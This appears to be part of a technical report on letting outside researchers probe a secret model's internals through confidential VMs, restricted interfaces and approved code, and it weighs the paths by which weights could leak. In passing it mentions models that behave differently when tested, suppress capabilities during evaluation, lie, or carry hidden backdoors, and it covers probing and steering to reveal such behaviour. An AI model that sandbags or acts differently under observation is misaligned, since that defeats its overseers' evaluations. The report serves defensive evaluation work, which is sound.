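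Checking GPU code also requires having it in a form that the checker can analyze. Guardian depends on PTX, but a library may include only machine code for some functions on a given GPU. Honeycomb analyzes machine code, but NVIDIA does not document its machine code as fully as AMD does. A version of Honeycomb for NVIDIA could instead check the PTX and trust NVIDIA's compiler to translate it faithfully. That seems acceptable here, because the owner must already trust NVIDIA's driver.

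GPUs since Hopper also have a special copying unit, which older checkers did not have to consider. It can fetch a whole block of an array using a descriptor, a small record of the array's address and shape that the function supplies. The address never appears in an ordinary read instruction, so adding a mask before ordinary reads would miss these copies.

Checking the descriptor when the program creates it would not be enough either, because the program can evidently change it after the driver has filled it in. The August 2026 driver has a bug that sets up some descriptors incorrectly on Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA's workaround is for the program to clear one bit of the descriptor itself. PTX also has an instruction for changing a descriptor while a GPU function is running. A checker would have to control every change to a descriptor, or refuse functions that use this copying unit and accept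 slower code.

Finally, the result needs testing in confidential mode. Guardian's basic design is compatible with NVIDIA's restrictions because its central process does not need MPS, as work from a single process can already run concurrently on the GPU. Guardian's effect on speed could differ in this mode, since copies between the processor and the GPU are much slower and the central process handles all of them.

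The best place for such a system is a separate process that holds neither the weights nor the model key. Researcher code would send GPU functions and data to this process and have no access to the GPU's device files. The process would check the functions and run them in its own context. An attacker would then have to defeat both the added checks and the page tables to reach the weights through a GPU function. Researcher code also could not send its own requests to the driver, which would remove much of the danger of giving it access to a GPU.

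The process would still have to pass code from an untrusted researcher to NVIDIA's compiler, which is large and may have flaws. The owner could run the compiler in another sandbox without a GPU device, so that an attacker who took over the compiler would have no direct access to the driver. The owner would also need to check the compiler's output, because a compromised compiler could leave out the added instructions. A machine-code checker like the one in Honeycomb would catch this, but nobody appears to have published one for current NVIDIA GPUs.

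## Moving researcher code to a second confidential virtual machine

Even with checks on GPU functions, researcher code and the model server share a guest kernel and a GPU driver. The model owner can end this sharing by running the researcher code in its own confidential VM (the "researcher VM") and keeping the weights and the model server in another (the "model VM"). The two VMs exchange only requests and permitted signals, such as activations, over an encrypted connection.

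NVIDIA aims to protect a confidential VM from other tenants as well as the host, and the researcher VM is another tenant. Researcher code that takes over its own VM's kernel and GPU driver still has no access to the model VM's memory or GPU session keys. It could reach the weights only by exploiting a flaw in how the model server handles requests or by bypassing the hardware's isolation.

As in the two-kernel layout, the researcher can have root and keep the analysis code and unused test questions private. The researcher VM can also have its own GPU, and the researcher can change that GPU's driver without a new measurement for the model VM.

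But the owner loses control over the activations. A researcher with root can copy them anywhere the researcher VM can connect, so the owner should treat every signal that leaves the model VM as disclosed. If the activations must not go further, the researcher VM needs a locked-down image with no root access and no network connection except to the model VM, which takes away much of the researcher's freedom.

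### How the two machines check each other

The host carries the traffic between the machines and could put its own program in the middle, so each machine needs proof of what is at the other end. In ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's cybersecurity agency recommends open protocols such as RA-TLS. These tie an ordinary encrypted connection (TLS) to attestation evidence. A session could start like this:

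1. The owner and the researcher agree on the expected measurements of both images.
2. Each VM creates a temporary key pair in its protected memory and requests an attestation report that includes a hash of the public key.
3. The VMs exchange reports. Each checks the signature and measurements, and confirms that the other holds the matching private key.
4. They open an encrypted connection with those keys. The model server accepts requests in the agreed format and refuses everything else.

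The two images cannot each contain the other's expected hash, because adding a hash to one image changes that image's own hash. At least one virtual machine therefore has to receive the other's expected hash after boot, signed by a party whose public key is already in the receiving machine's image.

### Confidential Containers and Kata

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, automates much of this with Kubernetes, which is widely used to run containers across a group of servers. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and all pods on a server normally share its kernel. A related project, Kata Containers, instead gives each pod a small virtual machine, which can be a confidential VM if the server has a suitable AMD or Intel processor. Containers in the same pod still share a kernel, so the owner must put the model server and the researcher code in separate pods.

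NVIDIA's reference design adds GPUs. Software in each guest starts the containers under a fixed policy and refuses other commands from the host, such as a request to run a program in a container. According to Kata Containers, the GPU can be attached only when the VM launches, so a researcher who later needs one has to start a new VM. NVIDIA also requires the design's software to run directly on the physical server, so an owner cannot rent one confidential VM and divide it into two this way.

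The project's key service, Trustee, checks each machine much as a model owner's key service does before releasing a model key. In Red Hat's version, Trustee verifies the processor evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service. By default, it releases a secret only if both checks pass.

That secret can be a key pair for network authentication. The two VMs could then use ordinary TLS, because only a machine that had passed attestation would have the right key. Both parties would have to trust whoever ran Trustee. They should not use ordinary Kubernetes settings to specify what one VM should expect of the other, since NVIDIA warns that these settings can still be manipulated.

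A second machine adds a second set of reference values to maintain, and a firmware or image update on either machine can stop a session until somebody approves the update. A researcher VM without a GPU needs only the processor evidence, which reduces this work.

### Which GPUs each machine can have

Multi-Instance GPU is unavailable in confidential mode, so each machine gets whole GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first full version of the design list these options:

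| GPU | One GPU in a confidential VM | Several GPUs in a confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | Yes, in Hopper's eight-GPU mode |
| B200 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | No |

Every GPU on the server must be in confidential mode, and a VM that uses more than one GPU must be assigned all of the server's GPUs. Kata's example assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one VM. A model that needs two GPUs therefore takes the whole server, and a researcher VM with a GPU has to run on another server. The second server can be smaller if it is only used to analyze activations.

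For a model that fits on one GPU, NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether the all-GPUs rule applies. The release notes apply it only to VMs with several GPUs, but *Supported Platforms* applies it to single-GPU VMs too, which would leave no GPU for the researcher VM on the same server. The *Supported Platforms* statement is probably a mistake, because Kata Containers describes one GPU per pod as a supported mode, but the owner should confirm this with NVIDIA. Red Hat's version of Kata Containers currently allows only one confidential GPU per pod, so it cannot run a model that needs several.

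Newer hardware may allow a finer division. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested an eight-GPU B300 server that can assign groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs to different confidential VMs, and ran separate tenants at the same time. A model could use four GPUs while the researcher used two others. But neither tenant could attest the host software that configures the links among the GPUs, or the routes that software had set. The tests also don't establish that NVIDIA's reference design supports this arrangement.

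### How long activations take to move

Activations travel from the model's GPU to the model VM's main memory, across a network to the researcher VM, and sometimes into a second GPU. NVIDIA's design does not support direct PCIe transfers between GPUs, so the data must pass through main memory.

The model from the earlier example has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 activations per layer, so it produces 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. This gives the earlier figure of 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens. That figure counts one set of values per layer, and a study of attention patterns or other intermediate results would add more data.

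Yin and Wang measured transfers from the GPU to the processor in confidential mode at 10.35 gigabytes per second on an H200 and 12.08 on a B300. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 10.7 on a B200. The table converts these rates into transfer times. Its network rows use the nominal speeds of 10- and 100-gigabit connections rather than measured speeds.

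| Part of the route | Gigabytes per second | One layer, a million tokens (16 GB) | 80 layers, a million tokens (1.3 TB) | 80 layers, a billion tokens (1.3 PB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to processor | 10.35 | 1.6 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 35 hours |
| B200 to processor | 10.7 | 1.5 seconds | 2.0 minutes | 34 hours |
| B300 to processor | 12.08 | 1.4 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 30 hours |
| B300 to processor, several processes | 39.98 | 0.4 seconds | 33 seconds | 9 hours |
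| 10-gigabit network | 1.25 | 13 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 100-gigabit network | 12.5 | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 29 hours |

If the server sends each batch as soon as it is ready, the slowest part of the route determines the total time. The million-token export then takes about two minutes over the faster network and 17 minutes over the slower one.

Real transfers will take longer because network data from a confidential VM has to pass through a staging buffer and the connection adds its own encryption. Asad and Grunseid say transfers between servers are harder in confidential mode but did not measure them, so an owner should test the network before promising a schedule.

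Older set-ups can also be slower. Yang, Sonji and Jog's *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* reports at most 3.03 gigabytes per second on an H100, in the opposite direction, from processor to GPU. With the processor's clock fixed at 2.1 gigahertz, one core could encrypt only 3.36 gigabytes per second. At 3.03 gigabytes per second, 1.3 terabytes would take about seven minutes.

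Transfer speed also depends on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that extra threads in one GPU context did not speed up transfers from a B200, and 16 threads slowed them slightly. Yin and Wang got the higher B300 rate by using several processes. They also found that in confidential mode, PyTorch's usual command for copying in the background makes the calling thread wait. A model server that exports activations from its main thread would pause at each copy, so a separate worker thread should do the copying.

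### Which studies can run on a separate machine

Most studies of activations move so little data that the researcher's code can run on a separate machine. The 164 megabytes of training data in the earlier classifier example would cross even the slower network in a fraction of a second. Steering with a fixed vector also works, because the researcher sends the vector once and the server applies it. Training a large neural network on one layer's activations from a billion tokens would move about 16 terabytes, which would take less than four hours on a 10-gigabit connection.

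Collecting every layer's activations for a billion tokens is much harder. The 1.3 petabytes would need storage and take a day or more to transfer. The model's GPUs might also have to wait for the network, because a 100-gigabit connection can carry all the activations for about 9,500 tokens per second, and a large model on eight GPUs can process prompts faster than that. It makes more sense to compute averages or select layers next to the model and send only the results.

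Studies that change activations while the model runs are another reason to keep researcher code near the model. Suppose the code replaces one token's activations at all 80 layers. At each layer, the model has to stop, send out 16 kilobytes and wait for the replacement. Based on Asad and Grunseid's figures, each copy takes a little over 30 microseconds, so the 160 copies take about 5 milliseconds. If each network round trip takes 100 microseconds, the 80 trips add another 8 milliseconds. Doing this for every token of a 1,000-token answer would add at least 13 seconds, not counting the researcher's own calculations.

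The delay could be larger, because Yin and Wang put the setup time for each copy into the GPU at about 330 microseconds. At that rate, the 80 returning copies alone would take about 26 milliseconds per token. A researcher could tolerate this for a few conversations, but it would be expensive for a large experiment because the model's GPUs would be idle much of the time.

Code that has to read the weights themselves cannot move to the researcher VM, since sending the weights there would defeat the purpose of separating the machines.

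The owner should also limit the connection's speed to what the study needs. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If researcher code took over the model server, it could send all of them out over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 seconds.

### Whether the machines need separate servers

Two confidential VMs on one server still share processor caches and other hardware. Kaiser, a principal systems engineer at NVIDIA, concludes in his slides for the June Confidential Computing Summit that "where tenants are mutually distrustful, isolation has to be physical" (*If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, 2026). He recommends giving each tenant its own server and its own Kubernetes control system, because one leaked credential in a shared control system could expose every tenant.

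His main example is TDXRay, a 2026 attack on Intel's confidential VMs. In his account, a neighboring tenant reconstructed a prompt word for word by watching which parts of a shared cache a language model used while splitting the prompt into tokens. The attack did not need to break the memory encryption, because the encryption did not hide the pattern of accesses.

Kaiser counts 39 named attacks since 2023 on resources that tenants share. This is his own count, and the totals for each layer on a later slide add up to only 37. More importantly, separate servers would not stop all of these attacks. One of them, BadAML, requires only control of the command that launches the virtual machine, which the cloud operator still has on a dedicated server. Another uses about $1,000 of parts to read keys from the memory bus, which requires physical access rather than a neighboring tenant. In the abstract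 for the same session, Kaiser (2026) was also milder than in the slides, promising practical steps toward "true multi-tenancy".

ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate protection against attacks by neighboring tenants and recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer. It advises dedicated hardware or a trusted provider only for customers who fear the cloud operator itself.

TDXRay is also less of a concern for a model owner than for a company with many customers, because in a session with one researcher, the prompts it could reveal are the researcher's own. The model key is a better target for an attacker than those prompts, but it can be erased before the researcher VM starts. Other side channels remain possible, so separate servers are still safer for very valuable weights. They may also cost little extra, since a researcher VM without a GPU can run on an inexpensive server,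 and NVIDIA's rules already require a second server for a researcher who needs a GPU beside a multi-GPU model.

For some tasks, a narrow interface inside one machine may be enough. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* runs programs from parties that do not trust each other as WebAssembly components in a single AMD confidential VM. WebAssembly is a program format in which each component has its own memory and can call only the functions it has been given. A component could receive a batch of activations and return a score without access to files, the network or the GPU driver. The full design made a test workload 6.18% slower on average, and confidential mode accounted for less than one percentage point of the slowdown.

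The test did almost no input or output and used no GPU, so the figure is weak evidence about moving terabytes of activations. The components also share a WebAssembly runtime and guest kernel, and a flaw in either could expose the weights. This approach suits short calculations on activations that would be slow to export, but a second machine is better for a researcher who wants root access, large libraries or a GPU.

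## Giving researchers an interface to the model's internals

If researcher code runs in a separate container, at a lower privilege level or on a second machine, it can reach the model only by sending requests to the model server. The model owner therefore has to decide which requests the server will accept. A restricted interface accepts only operations on a fixed list, called an allow-list. The researcher names an operation and supplies the data, and the owner's code performs the operation in the process that holds the weights.

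An ordinary chat service takes in and returns only text. A white-box interface also lets researchers run operations on the model's internals. How well it protects the weights depends on how much each operation allows and how safely the server reads the data sent with each request.

### Four operations

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has proposed an interface with four operations: activation capture, steering, expert-routing analysis and input gradients. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the proposal in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing services and provided the platform for Pour Demain's tests.

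For activation capture, the researcher sends a prompt with a list of layers and token positions. The server copies the activations at those points while the model processes the prompt. The researcher can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that detects, for example, whether the model is lying. Once the probe works, the researcher can send it to the server instead of collecting more activations. A linear probe consists of a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b*. For activations *h*, the server returns

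score = *w* · *h* + *b*

In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, this replaces 8,192 numbers with one, which greatly reduces egress.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher sends a vector *v*, a strength *α* and the layers to change. At each of those layers, the server replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

and the model continues from there. The researcher gets back the text that the steered model writes. If *v* represents the model's awareness of being tested, a negative *α* may make the model behave more as it would in normal use. The alignment evaluations of Mythos Preview included steering, according to Apollo Research.

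Expert-routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, which have many blocks of weights ("experts") in a layer and use only a few for each token. A small router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. The researcher sends prompts and gets back the chosen experts' index numbers and perhaps their scores. One use is to compare routing for dangerous questions that the model refuses with routing for similar questions that it answers.

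Input gradients show how sensitive an output is to each input token. The researcher sends a prompt and a target, such as a particular answer. The server calculates a loss *L*, which is lower when the model is more likely to give that answer. It then works backward through the model to find

∂*L*/∂*e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is the embedding of token *t*, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Researchers use these gradients to find the words that most influenced an answer, or to search for prompts that defeat a safeguard.

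The table gives approximate sizes for the earlier example model, with two bytes per activation. The routing row is based on each layer picking 8 of 256 experts.

| Operation | The researcher sends | The server returns | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Prompt, layers, token positions | Activations | 16 kilobytes per token and layer |
| Probe on the server | Prompt, layer, probe | A score | A few bytes per token |
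| Steering | Prompt, vector, strength, layers | Text | A few bytes per token |
| Expert routing | Prompt | Numbers of the chosen experts | 8 bytes per token and layer |
| Input gradients | Prompt, target answer | One gradient vector per token | 16 kilobytes per token |

All of these results depend on the weights, so a researcher who collects enough results might be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

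### Sending a description of the experiment

Researchers often want to combine operations in ways that the owner did not foresee. For example, they may want to average activations over several prompts, insert the average at another layer and measure how the answer changes. The owner could write a new operation for each experiment, or the researcher could send a description of the experiment in simple steps, which the server can check before it runs anything.

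Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) developed the second approach in *NNsight and NDIF*. NNsight is a Python library for describing experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs these experiments on large models. In the 2024 design, a request works as follows:

1. The researcher writes what looks like ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block.
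2. NNsight records the operations in that block without running them. The result is an "intervention graph", which lists the operations, the points where they read from the model and the points where they write to it.
3. NNsight sends the graph to the NDIF server, which already has the model loaded.
4. The server connects the graph to the model's own computation and runs both together.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

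In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the". The graph sets three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher needs only a few lines of code and never handles the weights.

A graph must not contain loops. For example, it cannot use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the earlier layer runs before that value exists.

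The researcher sends the graph once, so an experiment that changes activations at every layer avoids the repeated network trips it would need if the changes were made on a second machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer and back for each change. The two ran ordinary inference at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

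NDIF lets several researchers share one loaded model. To keep their experiments apart, the server blocks direct access to the parameters and permits only operations on an allow-list. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Because that code could interfere with other users, each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model.

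NDIF's allow-list doesn't have to keep weights secret, because the service hosts open-weight models. NNsight covers all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations and can express weight updates and whole training loops. An owner with secret weights would have to forbid many combinations of these operations. Even letting a researcher run a single layer on inputs they choose is dangerous, because the output can reveal the layer's weights directly.

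Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service gives no access to proprietary models, but they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the approach while keeping their parameters secret.

### Source code in newer versions of NNsight

More recent NNsight material describes a mechanism that protects the owner less than the intervention graph does. According to NNsight's guide, the library extracts the code from the marked block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. With a code change submitted to NNsight, the researcher's computer sends functions to the NDIF server as source code.

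Submitting Python code lets researchers use ordinary conditions and loops, which are awkward to express in a graph. But if the server runs that code in a thread of the model's own process, the code can reach the weights unless another mechanism confines it.

An allow-list is also harder to enforce on Python source than on a graph. A graph contains only operations the server recognizes, while a Python program can reach a forbidden function indirectly, for example through the attributes of a harmless object. An owner who wants the protection described in 2024 should accept only a graph in a simple data format and have the server build the operations itself. Otherwise, the owner should treat the request as untrusted code running beside the weights.

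### Python hooks in the model server

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a faster tool, vllm-lens, which Alan Cooney developed. It is a plugin for vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, and uses Python hooks, which are small functions that interpretability tools attach to a model's layers. These hooks are unrelated to those in NVIDIA's container toolkit.

Researchers must not be able to write their own hooks, because hooks run in the process that holds the weights. In vllm-lens, the hooks are part of the package, and the researcher supplies only data. According to the package description, *vLLM-Lens*, a request can contain a list of layers to capture, or steering vectors with their layers, positions and strengths. vllm-lens finds the parts of a batch that belong to each request, applies the hooks to them and returns the activations with the model's answer.

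An owner who installed vllm-lens without changes would therefore give researchers less freedom than NNsight does. The risk comes when researchers want more, such as a new hook. Adding one means editing the plugin's source, which the developers expect coding agents to do fairly easily. The project's announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, mentions plans for a Garçon-style interface. If that interface accepts arbitrary code as Garçon does, an owner with secret weights would have to leave it out. Another plugin, *vLLM.hook*, already encourages users to define their own hooks and covers attention patterns as well as activations.

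vllm-lens also has a smaller range than Pour Demain's proposal. It works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. This is enough for activation capture and steering, but the owner would have to add expert routing. Input gradients would be harder still because vLLM is built to run models rather than to calculate gradients. The owner could use another server for them, such as one based on Hugging Face's Transformers library, but the announcement puts Transformers at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed.

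| Tool | What the researcher sends | Code that touches the activations | Protection against hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight and NDIF, 2024 design | A graph of operations | The server's own operations | Allow-list, no direct access to parameters |
| NNsight, newer mechanism | Functions as source code | The researcher's | Depends on how the server confines the code |
| vllm-lens | Layer numbers, vectors, optional adapter | The plugin's hooks | Fixed set of hooks, but no stated defense against malicious requests |
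| vLLM.hook with custom hooks | Data for the installed hooks | Whatever hooks the owner installs | Depends on who writes the hooks |

### Malicious data

An interface that accepts no code can still have flaws in the software that reads requests. vLLM had one in a feature that lets users send embeddings in place of text. According to GitLab's advisory, vLLM loaded users' arrays without checking them properly, and PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned off a check on sparse arrays by default. Sparse arrays store only some of their values, along with each value's position. A malicious array could contain a false position, and vLLM would then write a value outside the memory reserved for the array when expanding it to full size.

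This could crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code on it. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1. A steering vector is also an array from the researcher, so a white-box interface needs the same care. The owner could put a small gateway program in front of the model server, with no access to the weights, the model key or the GPU:

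1. The gateway receives a request and rejects it if it is too large.
2. It checks the operation's name, the layer numbers, and the type and exact size of every array. It accepts only plain arrays with all values present.
3. It builds a new request from the checked values and sends that to the model server. It never forwards the original.
4. The server's results go through the owner's egress checks before they reach the researcher.

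In vllm-lens, a request can also include the file path of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behavior. The gateway should not let researchers specify paths on the server, but it can offer a short list of adapters that the owner has checked.

The gateway works only if researcher code cannot bypass it. A model split across several GPUs or servers may use PyTorch's distributed features to pass data between its parts. vLLM's security guide warns that these features are for internal use only, not for untrusted networks. By default, some of vLLM's internal addresses are on the local machine, where researcher code in the same guest could reach them. That code therefore needs its own network namespace, with access only to the gateway's socket.

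The owner may want to hide the model's architecture too. NNsight requests refer to parts of the model by name, and those names reveal how the model is built. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone for their own method includes deferred execution that masks the architecture. The owner could give layers code names, but the length of an activation vector would still reveal the model's width.

### A proposed architecture for outside evaluations

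*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, combines an interface of this kind with confidential computing. According to the paper, model providers refuse to let evaluators look inside their models because the access could expose trade secrets. Evaluators want this access to find problems that prompts cannot reliably reveal, such as capabilities that a model suppresses during testing, hidden mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that remains after the developer tried to remove it.

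The proposed architecture has three parts. Confidential computing protects the model and the evaluation from the machine's operator. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator analytical signals but not the raw parameters. A controlled egress pipeline limits how much the evaluator could extract through those signals.

The paper's threat model therefore has to cover an evaluator who is allowed to use the system but wants more than the permitted results. Attestation does not stop such a person, so the interface has to reject requests for parameters, and the egress pipeline has to limit what a long series of permitted requests can reveal. The paper also analyzes the risks that remain after these measures, so it does not treat them as complete protection.

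The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that more providers will accept one. The distribution depends largely on who runs the servers and who builds the software image. A provider that does both has the most control over its weights, but the evaluator then has to check that the provider's software returns real results from the right model. If a neutral organization runs the servers, neither side has to give the other physical control, but both have to trust that organization with whatever the hardware does not protect.

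The paper calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready" but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be implemented and tested. This is a large gap for a model owner, because that layer has to keep the evaluator away from the weights. The paper recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope.

### Pour Demain's test

Pour Demain, a think tank, has tested part of a similar design on a GPU. *Model Access for Evaluations*, by the privacy software developer OpenMined, describes a policy brief that Pour Demain wrote before that test. In the brief, Pour Demain argued that black-box tests were not enough for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI and called for "de facto white-box" evaluation alongside them. The brief used OpenMined's work with UK AISI as an example.

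In the later whitepaper, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, the model provider supplies the weights and the software that runs them, and the auditor supplies a dataset and test code. Both agree on the computation, a confidential VM runs it, and the auditor receives only the results. Access and egress controls restrict and monitor the exported data.

For a technical brief, Pour Demain then ran vllm-lens in a confidential environment on Tinfoil's platform and demonstrated the access controls. It used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. The model's weights are public, so the test had no secret weights to protect. The test showed that the software can run in this environment, but McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to attack the interface.

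Confidential mode reportedly made the model 33% to 38% slower when vllm-lens was attached, compared with a usual slowdown of only 5% to 7%. The reported measurements show where the difference comes from.

### What hooks cost in confidential mode

To produce one token, the CPU has to launch hundreds of separate functions on the GPU. vLLM normally records this sequence once, using CUDA Graphs, and replays the recording with a single command for each token. A replay executes only the recorded GPU work, so Python hooks don't run. vllm-lens therefore turns recording off, and the CPU issues every command separately, which is called eager mode.

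In confidential mode, each of those commands has to cross the encrypted connection to the GPU. McCann-Sayles and Verma compared three configurations:

| Configuration | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added by confidential mode | Same figure for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
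| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The post lists GLM-5.1's percentages separately, so the times in seconds seem to come from another model, which the post does not name. The 38% figure probably belongs to that model too, which would make the overhead for GLM-5.1 about 33%.

The hooks themselves take little time. With confidential mode on, vllm-lens was less than 3% slower than plain eager mode. With confidential mode off, it was slightly faster, which is probably random variation. Nearly all the extra time in confidential mode comes from issuing commands one by one.

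Eager mode is slow even without encryption. Turning recording off raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds, or 3.6 times as long. Moving from ordinary vLLM without encryption to vllm-lens in a confidential VM would raise the time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. About two thirds of that increase comes from the switch to vllm-lens and eager mode, so the figure of 33% to 38% greatly understates the full slowdown.

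The slowdown depends on the workload. In the developers' own benchmark, which generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model on an ordinary system, vllm-lens was only about 20% slower than vLLM without activation capture. vLLM can process many answers in the same batch, so each command gives the GPU more work and the time spent issuing commands matters less. Evaluators with thousands of prompts can therefore reduce the slowdown by running them in large batches.

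The slowdown may be worse on newer GPUs. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), also written for Tinfoil, reports that confidential mode raised the time to issue a GPU command on a B300 from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. That is about 3.5 times as long, compared with roughly twice as long on Hopper. If a token takes 1,000 commands, issuing them would take 26 milliseconds instead of 7.4.

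Their results also cast doubt on 5% to 7% as the normal overhead. With vLLM's standard settings, confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by about 30% when the server was busy and by more than 100% when it had few requests. Eager mode added another 25 to 35 percentage points. With software adapted to confidential mode, the increase was as low as 1%.

### Faster ways to capture activations

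McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest, as future work, keeping only the layers with hooks in eager mode and recording the rest. This would help most when the researcher wants activations from one or two layers.

A fixed interface might avoid eager mode. The owner could include the capture and steering steps in the recording as ordinary GPU operations. The GPU would copy the chosen layers' activations to a reserved buffer and add a steering vector from another buffer, which would contain zeros when nobody was steering. The server could change the buffers' contents between requests without making a new recording. This works only if the owner knows the operations in advance, so limiting researchers to a fixed interface could make the experiment faster as well as protect the weights.

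Some general vLLM settings also affect speed in confidential mode. By default, vLLM prepares the next token while it copies out the current one. Phala, another company that sells confidential computing, found that this saves about 3 milliseconds per token in normal operation but adds about 4 in confidential mode, where copying cannot overlap with other work. An owner should test these settings with activation capture switched on, since capture adds more copies.

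### Research that does not fit the interface

An interface can support fine-tuning by standard methods. The researcher sends training examples and a few settings, such as the learning rate. The server trains a LoRA adapter, keeps it in the confidential VM and returns a name that the researcher can use in later requests. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced training speed by 30% to 32% for LoRA and by 18% to 21% for training all the weights.

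Some new training methods could work in the same way. If a method changes only how the model's answers are scored, the researcher could calculate the scores outside and send them back to the server. But a method needs its own code in the training process if it changes how each weight is updated, adds a new kind of layer, or examines the weights to decide which ones to train. This matters for one of the problems in the ICML paper, which is finding out whether dangerous knowledge is really gone from a model. Evaluators may try to bring the knowledge back through fine-tuning, and a model that resists the standard method might not resist a new one.

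Open-ended analysis of the weights suits an interface even less well. A researcher might compare two versions of a model weight by weight, search for traces of a hidden backdoor, or decompose a layer's matrix to see what it does. The owner could offer a few fixed calculations, such as the size of the difference between two versions of each layer, but researchers usually choose the next calculation after seeing the last result. An operation flexible enough to allow that could also be used to copy the weights.

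The owner can add an operation whenever a researcher needs one, but somebody has to write it, review it and approve a new measurement of the image. That work is reasonable for a method that many evaluators will use. If a researcher wants to try ten variations in an afternoon, approving the researcher's code and running it next to the weights would be quicker for the owner.

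## Approving code that must run next to the model

When researcher code has to run in the process that holds the weights, the model owner has to rely on a reviewer to read the code, and the confidential VM runs only what the reviewer approved. The safety of the weights then depends on how well the reviewer judges what the code will do.

PySyft, an open-source Python library from OpenMined, is the most developed tool for this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early use at the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the platform's recommendations favored suggestive videos. They wrote their code using made-up data and explained what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data, and the researchers found no disproportionate boost for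 such videos. Only Dailymotion had secrets in that case. When the researcher also has secret test data, neither party wants to run the code on the other's computers, so OpenMined moved the procedure into a confidential VM.

### From mock model to released result

Trask and colleagues set out the current version, which Google DeepMind used in 2026 with one of its own models:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and inference code, and the researcher gathers the test data and test code. One of them launches a confidential VM with a GPU and PySyft installed.
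2. Each party requests an attestation report and compares it with the software it expects.
3. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock asset, a fake version of its model or dataset with the same interface as the real one. The other party uses it to develop and test code.
4. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
5. Each party reads what the other has left visible, then approves or refuses it.
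6. After both approvals, the machine runs the code and sends the result to one party or both, as they agreed when they submitted it.

The report in step 2 is a launch measurement, so it covers PySyft but not the code that arrives in step 4. PySyft has to make sure that the machine runs only code both parties approved. A flaw in PySyft could let unapproved code run, however carefully both parties reviewed the code they were shown.

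*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier version in which the weights entered the confidential VM only after both parties had approved the code. This order was safer for the model owner because the weights never shared a machine with code that the owner had refused. Each submission also came with written policies on its inputs, outputs and running conditions, and a shared log let both parties check every action in the project.

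Mock assets catch programming errors but are a poor substitute for the real model in research. A mock with random weights of the right shapes is enough to show that a script runs, but its activations contain no information about deception, so a researcher cannot use it to tune a deception probe. Only a real run shows whether an idea works, and every changed version needs a new approval. A realistic mock also reveals the model's architecture, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

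Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the whole process at 28 minutes and 3 seconds in a 2024 trial with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing and approving the computation. At that rate, ten variations of an experiment would take people about four and a half hours. The trial only ran a small model on five rows of data, and carefully reading real interpretability code would take much longer. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

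Approval also gives the model owner a veto over the research. An owner can refuse a program because it might leak weights or because it might produce an embarrassing result, and the researcher may not be able to tell which reason applied. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

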